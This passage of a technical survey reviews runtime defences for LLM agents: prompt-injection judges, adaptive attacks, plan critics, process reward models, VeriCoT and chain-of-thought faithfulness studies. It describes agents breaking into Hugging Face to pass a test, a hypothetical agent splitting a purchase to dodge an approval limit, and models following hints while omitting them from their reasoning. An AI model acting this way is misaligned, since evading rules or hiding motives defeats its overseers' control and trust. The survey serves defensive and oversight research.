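On Meta's benchmark of 600 scenarios, half of them with attacks, Llama 4 Maverick as the judge detected about 83% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. Smaller judges need less compute, but on AgentDojo they flagged so much harmless work that the agents completed far fewer tasks. A useful judge therefore has to be a large model that runs at every step, and Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend it mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions.

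The undefended rates in the table are out of date. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran 20 attack cases per condition on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted every attack without any defence, which leaves little for a judge to prevent on a fixed benchmark like this. However, Fable 5 also completed none of the users' tasks while under attack.

Attackers who adapt their wording are harder to defend against. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried such attacks on the small open model Qwen3-4B, undefended and with seven existing defences. The success rate of the best attack averaged 21.7% with fixed wording and 41.8% with adaptive wording. The defences mostly looked for signs of an injection in the incoming text, which an attacker can rewrite. The user's task stays the same however the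 attacker words the injection, so the researchers trained the agent to reason, after each tool result, about whether its next actions follow from that task. Six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded 2.92% of the time on average on one small open model and 3.75% on another.

This is good evidence for comparing actions with the task, but not for Task Shield or AlignmentCheck specifically. Neither was among the seven defences, and Jia and colleagues themselves list adaptive attacks as a weakness. A model-agnostic orchestrator can't use the new method because it requires training the model.

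### Critics that repair whole plans

An LLM can also review a plan in a single pass. A survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that a critic of this kind reached up to 90% recall (the share of real errors that it flags) and 100% precision (the share of its flags that are real errors). The figures come from *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) and cover much less than "plan verification" suggests.

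The data were 100 recordings of people doing household tasks, taken from the existing TEACh dataset and covering 15 goals and 1,408 actions in total. The critics checked what people had already done, rather than plans an agent had written and was about to run, in order to clean up the recordings for training other systems. Dantas and colleagues class the study as after-the-fact verification with a high risk of bias.

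The judge checks a sequence action by action, marks those to remove and names any that are missing. A second LLM then edits the sequence, and the two repeat this until the judge has no objections, up to five times. After three rounds, the judge had no objections to 96.5% of the sequences, though this doesn't show that they were correct.

No single judge achieved both 90% recall and 100% precision. Gemini 2.5 came closest, with 89% recall and 99% precision. GPT o4-mini found 90% of the errors in its best pairing, but one in five of its flags there was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but missed about a third of the errors. A rule-based checker reached only 22% recall, so the LLMs were useful for this job.

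The judges were good at catching local mistakes, such as switching off a microwave that nobody had switched on. They had trouble when the relevant actions were far apart, such as when someone picked up an object long before using it. In one false alarm, a judge marked picking up a second plate as a repetition, even though the goal was to set a dinner table.

### What a judge would need to catch the split purchase

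The three laptop orders would probably get past both AlignmentCheck and Task Shield. Each order for eight laptops is plainly related to the request for 24 and contributes to it, so the judge would be right to approve it as serving the employee's goal. Splitting the purchase breaks the company's rule, but neither system checks actions against that rule. AlignmentCheck compares actions with the user's message. Jia and colleagues note that Task Shield could also count goals in the system prompt, but they left those out of their tests.

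To catch the split, the judge would need to have:

- the approval rule, as a standard alongside the employee's request;
- the amounts and suppliers of the earlier orders, even after the trace has become too long to send in full;
- a record of whether a manager approved, which AlignmentCheck would normally withhold because it arrives as a tool result;
- a question about all the orders together.

These systems often consider only a few steps at a time. *VerifyLLM* (2025), which checks robot plans before they run, considers each action within a window of about five actions. If the agent compared prices and filed an invoice between orders, the first order could be outside such a window by the time the agent placed the third. If the three orders came from separate conversations, the trace of any single run would show only one of them.

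A program could keep the record and add up the amounts more reliably than an LLM. The judge would be more useful for deciding whether three orders are one purchase. If it had the original requests, it could tell a split order from the separate needs of three departments, which a rule that groups orders by supplier and day could not do. But the mistake with the second plate is a reason to send the judge's verdict to a manager instead of acting on it automatically. To keep the cost down, an orchestrator could call the judge only when a running total passes $10,000.

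### What does a goal permit?

A step can contribute to a goal even if the user would not allow it. Astra's simulated attacks on outside targets were attempts to solve the security challenge it had been given, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still trying to pass their test. A judge that checks only whether a step helps might have approved both. AlignmentCheck compares every action with the original request rather than the previous subgoal, which should make a long chain of subgoals easier to notice. But its instruction to pass anything related to the request makes such a chain harder to notice. For agents like these, the judge should also receive the authorised scope and check separately whether the action falls within it.

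Vague requests make the problem worse. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the user specifies the action and all its details, specifies the action but leaves the details to a document, or leaves even the action to the document. Attacks succeeded far more often in the last group, which would include a request like "Complete my to-do list." CaMeL can't complete this task, whereas Task Shield can treat each item on the list as a contribution to the request. However, an item added by an attacker would look like a contribution too. The agent could ask the user to clarify, but in *ASPI*, a 2026 study cited by Ma and colleagues, agents became much more vulnerable to injection while seeking clarification.

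Another option is to infer the permissions once, before any outside text arrives. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derives a scope from the user's request and checks tool calls against it. On 76 AgentDojo tasks, an LLM-written list of permitted tools alone gave much of the protection, and the finer limits added only a few points. The defended agent's estimated completion rate was 42–61%, compared with 67.1% for the undefended agent. The estimate may be too low because it counts every blocked task as failed, when a live agent might have found another permitted route.

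Legitimate detours are a problem for any such boundary. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that most instructions in outside data are harmless, and that the same sentence may be trustworthy in a website's own controls but not in a customer review. AlignmentCheck's judge doesn't receive tool results, so it can't make this distinction itself and depends on the agent's explanation for the detour. Task Shield's judge does receive instructions from tool results, along with the source tool's name, but this exposes it to the attacker's text. AgentDojo's tasks rarely need detours and average only about three and a half steps, so completion rates on longer tasks may be lower than those in the table.

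### Shared errors and hard limits

In Jia and colleagues' tests, the agent and the judge were the same model, so a text that misled one could easily mislead the other. Dantas and colleagues similarly point out that a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to critique itself. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), for example, an LLM checked its own solutions to block-stacking puzzles and approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Hariharan and colleagues' newer judges did much better on their household recordings, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A model-agnostic orchestrator can use a judge from a different provider than the agent's, which might make the two less likely to share errors.

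A judge can also give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found this when LLMs criticised plans, and it also happens in one of AlignmentCheck's published logs. An injection had switched an agent from shopping to listing saved apartments. The smallest judge, Llama 3.2 1B, flagged the action but gave the reason as a badly specified product search. A wrong explanation does no harm if the orchestrator just halts the agent, but it could with Task Shield, because the agent uses the judge's feedback to decide what to try next.

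A judge can't give the kind of guarantee that Soteria or CaMeL gives, and its advantages are mostly practical. Soteria and CaMeL need new rules for each domain, whereas AlignmentCheck used one fixed prompt for shopping, travel and messaging. A judge can also flag a pointless or suspicious step that nobody thought to forbid.

The two approaches can be combined by putting hard limits on the few actions that could do serious damage and using a judge for everything else. But in *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of permitted actions lowered completion of harmless banking tasks from 100% to 80% with both models, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. It seems safer to leave exceptions like this one to a person and let the judge only block calls that the rules allow. If the judge could approve exceptions, an attacker would only have to manipulate the judge to get past the hard limits.

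## Checking written reasoning step by step: process reward models and VeriCoT

AlignmentCheck and Task Shield compare an agent's actions with the user's goal. But an agent can pursue the right goal and still reason badly, for instance by miscounting the hours since a booking and then refusing a refund that the policy allows. Process reward models and logical checkers look for such mistakes in the chain of thought. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. A logical checker such as VeriCoT translates each step into a formula and uses a solver to test whether the formula follows from what came before. Researchers developed both methods on questions with known answers, and most of the evidence about them comes from such questions.

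### Process reward models

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 solve competition mathematics problems with one step per line. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They mostly saw solutions that the current reward model had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these reveal errors it misses. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

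The researchers then trained a model to predict, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer is right and so rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

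For each of 500 test problems, each reward model was used to pick one of 1,860 solutions. The process model's picks were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model's picks and 69.6% for the most common answer. The two models were trained on different data, but judging the steps also did better in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions.

A runtime check receives one piece of reasoning and must either accept it or identify which step is wrong. This is a different task from picking the best of 1,860 solutions.

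Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for cheaper ones. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), Math-Shepherd samples continuations from a step and rates the step by whether they reach the correct answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that a wrong step can still be rated well, because it sometimes leads to the right answer. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

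### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first mistake in a mathematics solution. Experts reviewed about 3,400 solutions, marking the first wrong step in each or marking the solution as correct, and the verifier must give the same answer. Later mistakes don't count because, as *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, it is hard to say whether a step that relies on a wrong result is itself wrong.

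If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes, the score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that approves everything has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores 0.

Two newer benchmarks apply the same score to other material. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them proofs or other open-ended tasks. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. Sun and colleagues had people annotate 3,595 solutions to problems outside mathematics, covering four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning.

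| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 77.8 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general model) | 52.6 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 (general model) | – | 69.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (general model) | 72.7 | – | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general model) | 83.4 | – | 63.8 |

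The best process reward model's score falls by more than half on either new benchmark. Llama scored 2.5 on Hard2Verify because it approved almost everything. Its plain average of a and b was 49.4%, which, combined with the 2.5, implies that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues report the same tendency in weak verifiers generally.

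Stronger general models find more errors but also raise more false alarms. On flawed solutions in LSR-Ben, the large Qwen model missed the first error 56.7% of the time and flagged a correct step before it 16.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 without extended thinking missed the error 18.1% of the time and flagged too early 41.7% of the time. Qwen therefore identified the right step in 27% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 40%. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 50.1 to 58.9 but barely changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's (63.8 to 64.4).

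### One argument through VeriCoT

A process reward model returns a score and usually no reason for it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a checker that states what each step depends on. It keeps a growing set K of accepted statements. For each new step it does the following, where K ⊨ F means that F must be true if everything in K is true:

1. An LLM translates the step into a formula F in first-order logic, a language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. If several attempts fail, the step is "untranslatable".
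2. A solver called Z3 tests whether K ⊨ ¬F. If so, the step is a "contradiction".
3. The solver tests whether K ⊨ F. If so, F joins K.
4. If neither holds, an LLM looks for missing premises P in the question, the source document or common sense, and discards any that conflict with K. If K and P together imply F, then P and F both join K. Otherwise the step is "ungrounded".

An LLM judge can also review whether the premises are acceptable.

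In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and the chain of thought has four steps:

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." K is empty, so nothing supports this yet. The LLM finds the same statement in the question and adds it as a premise.
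2. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." This becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. K contains a birth year but no rule about ages, so the LLM supplies one from common sense: a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.
3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The document's rule covers everyone under 21, which includes everyone aged 18 or younger, so the step follows from the document.
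4. "Therefore, Charlie qualifies." This follows from K without any new premise. If the step had claimed that he doesn't qualify, the solver would have reported a contradiction.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would also report a contradiction if the second step were that Charlie is at most 15. By their definitions, that step should be ungrounded, because someone aged 14 is both at most 18 and at most 15. A contradiction would need another premise, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one. The designers mixed up the two verdicts in a four-step example, so an LLM writing formulas quickly probably can too.

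The check on the first step also proves little. The premise is identical to the step, so the solver proves only that a statement implies itself, and whether the step is correct depends on whether the LLM read the question correctly. Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the premises or the translation are correct. The translation can go wrong in the same ways as Soteria's policy formulas.

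### What a pass predicts

The tests used three sets of questions: ProofWriter (artificial logic puzzles), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about US tax law). VeriCoT used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate and to find premises. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Questions | Chains that passed | Right answer if passed | Right answer if failed |
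|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer, and it is on the logic puzzles. On BioASQ, however, passing chains were only about four percentage points more likely to end in the right answer than failing ones. Only about 86 chains passed on BioASQ and 56 on SARA, so chance could account for the difference between passing and failing chains on both datasets.

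When a chain fails VeriCoT's check but still ends in the right answer, VeriCoT may have caught a real error in the reasoning. In a published BioASQ case, the chain included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), followed by the conclusion that large drug molecules could pass. VeriCoT added the premise that those molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons and found the contradiction. Other failures matter less. One tax-law chain failed because it contained the phrase "there might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's logic can't express possibility.

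The study compared VeriCoT's verdicts with final answers, not with human grades of the steps, so it is unknown how often VeriCoT is wrong when it marks a step as failed. An LLM judge, not a person, assessed the premises and accepted 84% to 96% of them, depending on the dataset and the type of premise.

The pass rates depend mostly on the search for premises. When Feng and colleagues switched it off, the rates dropped to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. People leave out obvious premises too, so a checker that required complete written arguments would reject nearly everything.

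VeriCoT can also send the problems it flags back to the model for revision. On ProofWriter, this raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, the pass rate rose by 8 and 10 points and accuracy by about one. Many of the revisions therefore changed the text enough to pass the check without changing the answer. In the tax-law case, the model passed by deleting the hedging sentence. The sentence was unnecessary there, but an agent that learns to drop its caveats would be harder to supervise.

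*VeriGate* (2026) warns of a similar effect in training, where models optimised against a process reward model learn to exploit its flaws. An orchestrator that sends a step back until it passes also favours steps that exploit those flaws, though less strongly.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

One reason to check a model's reasoning steps even when its final answer is right is that reasoning that succeeded by luck may fail on the next task. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports that between 50% and 69% of the correct answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. In one example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then makes a multiplication error that happens to give the correct answer of 12.

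The study covered 10,734 written solutions (traces) from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles) and ARC (school science). Each model answered about 300 questions per dataset under each of four conditions: ordinary prompting, prompting with the relevant facts supplied, an instruction to verify each step, and an instruction to critique the finished reasoning. None of the tasks involved an agent calling tools.

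LLM judges scored each step 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong. Advani counted a trace as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. The 50% and 69% are averages for Mistral and Qwen over the three datasets. Results for individual model and dataset pairs range from 44% (Mistral on GSM8K) to 84% (Qwen on HotpotQA).

The cut-off is more lenient on longer solutions. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a ten-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.9 and counts as sound, even if that step decides the answer. The paper also describes its method inconsistently. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judges, while the appendix lists a DeepSeek model and a later Gemini and describes a yes-or-no verdict instead of the three-point scale. In the appendix, the judge must decide whether the supplied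 context fully supports a step, so a correct step that draws on general knowledge could fail. The study is fair evidence that small models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning, but the percentages are uncertain, and the models tested are far weaker than those behind today's leading agents.

Telling the models to check themselves mostly made their reasoning slightly worse. Supplying relevant facts helped, though for two of the datasets the facts supplied were a breakdown of the correct solution.

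Advani also trained a small classifier to predict which traces the judges would label as flawed. It runs in 5–10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about a hundredth of the time an LLM judge takes. On the 20% of traces held out for testing, its F1 was 0.86. Unlike the F1 above, this one combines precision and recall, averaged over the flawed and sound classes. Of the traces the classifier flagged, 88% were flawed by the judges' standard.

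The classifier uses seven structural features, such as the number of steps, and a numerical summary of the text's meaning. That summary probably doesn't record whether a model multiplied by 0.2 or 0.15. The classifier could do fairly well just by recognising which model and dataset a trace came from, because flaws were nearly twice as common in some combinations as in others. The test traces came from the same models and datasets as the training traces, so the score of 0.86 is weak evidence that the classifier would work on a new model. A model-agnostic orchestrator would have to retrain, or at least retest, the classifier each time it added a model.

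### False alarms over a long run

A checker that examines every step can make a mistake at each one. If it flags 1% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 39.5% of sound 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% of sound 200-step runs. To keep the rate to 5% over 50 steps, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in a thousand.

Real errors probably aren't independent. If a checker misreads a phrase, an agent that uses that phrase ten times will set off ten false alarms in a single run. At the same average error rate, fewer than 39.5% of runs would have a false alarm.

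However, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step is optimistic for current models. GPT-5.5 flagged a sound step too early in 41.7% of the flawed LSR-Ben solutions, and solutions in that benchmark average about 14 steps. Even if all 14 steps came before the real error, the rate would be nearly 4% per step, enough to cause a false alarm in about 85% of sound 50-step runs. This conversion is rough because GPT-5.5 read each solution once as a whole. The true rate per step is likely to be higher, since fewer than 14 sound steps usually come before an error.

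A related problem is that Lightman and colleagues' scoring rule penalizes longer solutions. Fifty steps that each have a 99% chance of being correct multiply to 0.605, while five steps at 95% multiply to 0.774. A pass mark of 0.7 would reject the long solution and accept the short one, even though each step of the long one is more likely to be correct.

Checking flagged steps a second time would reduce false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly flag 1% of sound steps and their errors are independent, both would flag the same sound step only 0.01% of the time, and about 0.5% of sound 50-step runs would have a confirmed false alarm. But if each checker catches 80% of real errors, requiring both to agree lowers that to 64%. The two checkers may also share errors, just as an agent and its judge can.

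### When the steps are actions

Most of an agent's steps are actions, not claims that can be true or false. "Search the customer's old orders" doesn't follow logically from earlier steps, and whether it was a good step depends on what it leads to. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers who extend process reward models to agents therefore have to use the eventual outcome to estimate whether an action was right. In mathematics, a researcher can sample a hundred continuations from one step and use only tokens, but a purchasing agent can't place real orders a hundred times to see how they turn out.

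Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs by their effect on the task: +1 for progress, 0 for reasonable exploration that achieved little, and −1 for a mistake or harm. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. The two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, while three leading LLMs of the time matched the final labels on only 67–72%. The 20 models tested as judges tended to favour positive labels and had trouble telling exploration from error.

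A live checker would have a harder task than these judges, because the benchmark gives them the complete run, including what happened after each step. The annotators also had the official solutions.

An agent can also fail after taking mostly correct steps, or succeed despite some wrong ones. On one set of tool-calling tasks, 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, while 14% of the steps in successful HotpotQA runs were wrong. Stopping an agent at its first wrong step would have ended some of the runs that went on to succeed.

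VeriCoT has another difficulty with actions because it never removes a statement it has accepted. Suppose a coding agent notes that a test fails, repairs the code and then notes that the test passes. If the formulas don't include times, the second statement contradicts the first, although both were true when the agent wrote them. The formula for Charlie's age avoids this problem because it includes the year. An agent's formulas would need a similar marker for everything that can change, such as stock levels, prices and permissions.

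Many of an agent's premises also come from outside its reasoning. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had a separate program try to recover the answer from the written steps alone, without the question. It succeeded for 98% of the correct answers on GSM8K but only 38.5% of those on HotpotQA, where the steps depend on facts that must be looked up. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a verifier to judge both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it.

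A document can support a premise that is false. VeriCoT's judge checks only whether a premise matches its source, so the forged bill that defeats a weak CaMeL policy would pass here too, because the bill does give that account number and the payment follows from it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face likewise got their mistaken belief about the scorer from a published paper.

A valid argument can also serve the wrong goal. In the laptop case, the agent might reason that purchases above $10,000 need approval and each order costs $8,000, so no order needs approval. Every step is sound on a literal reading of the rule, so a process reward model would have no mathematical or logical error to find. A separate problem is that the written argument may not be the agent's real reason.

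VeriCoT might still help here. The conclusion follows only if each order is a separate purchase, which the agent didn't state. VeriCoT would have to add that premise to complete the proof. An LLM judge could easily accept it as common sense, but a manager who saw it on a list would know what to object to.

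## Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer: the hint experiments

The laptop agent might write that it placed three orders because the supplier ships at most eight laptops at a time. The argument could pass VeriCoT even if the agent really split the purchase to stay under the approval limit, and a closer reading of the text wouldn't reveal this. Researchers get around the problem by planting a cause of their own and checking whether the model's text mentions it:

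1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The share that does is the faithfulness score.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert, and the models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

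### Anthropic's study of 2025

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by Redwood Research, reproduces the six hints. If X is the hinted option, they are:

- Sycophancy: the user mentions thinking that the answer is X.
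- Consistency: the conversation contains an earlier turn in which the model apparently answered X.
- Visual marker: a black square stands beside the right answer in ten worked examples, and beside X in the real question.
- Metadata: a tag attached to the question lists X as the answer.
- Leaked grader: a piece of code, supposedly hidden from the model, accepts only X.
- Unauthorised access: a message tells the model that it has broken into the system and that the answer is X, and leaves it to decide whether to use this.

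Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Written reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models had room to mention it. The scores are corrected for chance, because a model that changes its first answer at random will sometimes pick the hinted option.

Anthropic also trained models by rewarding wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to use the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young suggests that such training actively separates behaviour from stated reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in training encouraged the models to mention the hint.

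### Hints and the models of 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, later described these tests as uninformative because newer models hardly used the hints. The Redwood replication tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the black square on 24% of the questions where it pointed to a wrong answer. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely acknowledged them, but only summaries of their reasoning were available, and these may have left out some acknowledgements. An automated research system carried out the experiments, and the post's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

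All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points when the reasoning had to mention the hint and rely on it, and about 21 when a mention was enough. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a correct hint counts only if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes find the right answer on a second attempt without help. Dropping the questions where this happened reduced the gap from 34 points to 19. Young cites a more extreme result from logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, which these studies didn't test, a shortcut that works would be less likely to appear in their reasoning than one that misleads them.

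Young's own study covered 12 open-weight models, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. For example, the rates for two models with 32 billion parameters were 56.3% and 81.0%.

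A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an orchestrator that received only the final answer would usually see no sign of the hint.

### What counts as a mention

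Young's faithfulness figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have been updated between the two studies. The choice of LLM judge may also contribute to the gap. In the Redwood replication, Claude 3 Opus gave DeepSeek-R1 a score close to Anthropic's, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as far more faithful.

Some of the texts are hard to classify. In one, DeepSeek-R1 works through a contract law question, reaches option B, and notes that the metadata also gives B. Claude 3 Opus classified the answer as dependent on the hint, and Claude Opus 4.8 classified it as independent.

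The scoring rule matters as much as the judge. In the data from *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a method that starts with a keyword search counted 97.3% of the texts as acknowledging a professor's suggestion. A judge that also required the answer to depend on the suggestion accepted only 53.9%. Young concludes from such differences that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. The evidence supports the weaker claim that current methods don't measure it reliably. Comparisons between models are safer when both scores come from the same judge and the same hints, but the ranking can still change with the scoring method. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranked third of the 12 models by one of Young's methods and ninth by the other.

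### Does leaving out the hint make the text unfaithful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating reasoning text as an explanation of the model, and estimates that almost a quarter of papers that use chains of thought do this. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful text from incomplete text. A model's computation is spread over a large network, so any readable account has to leave most of it out.

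The hint test marked at least 80% of the texts from three small open models as unfaithful. Two other tests were then applied to the texts that had failed. The first replaces the whole text with three dots and counts the text as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20% of the texts passed in many settings, and up to 60% passed in one. The second test retrains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

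These tests measure whether the written reasoning affects the answer, not whether it mentions the hint. Their results vary by model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether answers depended on individual steps and found that under 18% of steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, compared with 74–88% in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks.

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from mixing prompts and texts. Let q be the question, q′ the question with a hint, r the reasoning written for q, and r′ the reasoning written for q′. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

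direct effect = p(q′, r) − p(q, r)

indirect effect = p(q, r′) − p(q, r)

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, followed by reasoning the model wrote with the hint present. With a hint from a professor, this effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

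*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how written reasoning could omit what drove the answer. A model repeatedly chooses which consideration to raise next, and hidden information can bias those choices while every sentence stays plausible. A checker that looks for logical errors would find none.

A third argument, from Zaman and Srivastava, is weaker. They sampled each question many times and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, it rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment drew more texts, not longer ones. Faithful@k also can't fall as k grows. If each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@k would be about 0.89 for 16 texts. An orchestrator normally has one text for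 one action, so the 13% is the relevant figure.

### Reasoning that a task requires

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that safety work may not need complete faithfulness. It treats the written reasoning as a scratchpad that a model uses for work it can't easily do without one. A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but a harmful plan with many steps may require the scratchpad.

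Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models from six families in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (2026). A simple hint gives the answer, while a complex hint makes the model calculate it. For example, a complex hint can set A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, and give the answer as the letter for (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

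All the models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same option without a hint, by 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for gpt-oss-120b. With complex hints, the difference was never more than 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot warns that the models may have been less inclined to follow a complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without written steps, but most of the others couldn't, so a task that forces one model to show its reasoning may not force its successor to do so.

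Necessary reasoning can still leave out a cause. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. Then they deleted one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least a thousand new texts to estimate how often the diagnosis was still right. If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then

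R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced. With rates of 50% and 40%, for example, R would be 20%.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. When Bürger and colleagues added the missing fact after the model had written its reasoning, it had only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, which suggests that most of the influence came through the text. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, part of the influence came through the text. As they argue, such text may be a real part of the computation, but a monitor reading it still wouldn't learn that the patient's sex mattered.

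The two results are compatible. Calculating (X + D) mod 4 takes the model several steps, while a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without the model spending any step on it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence becomes visible once the model needs enough consecutive steps to process it, but they haven't tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed a long plan, and their reasoning revealed it. Noticing that $8,000 is less than $10,000 takes almost no reasoning, so the laptop agent's motive could easily be missing from its written reasoning.

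### A jury that accepted a false vulnerability

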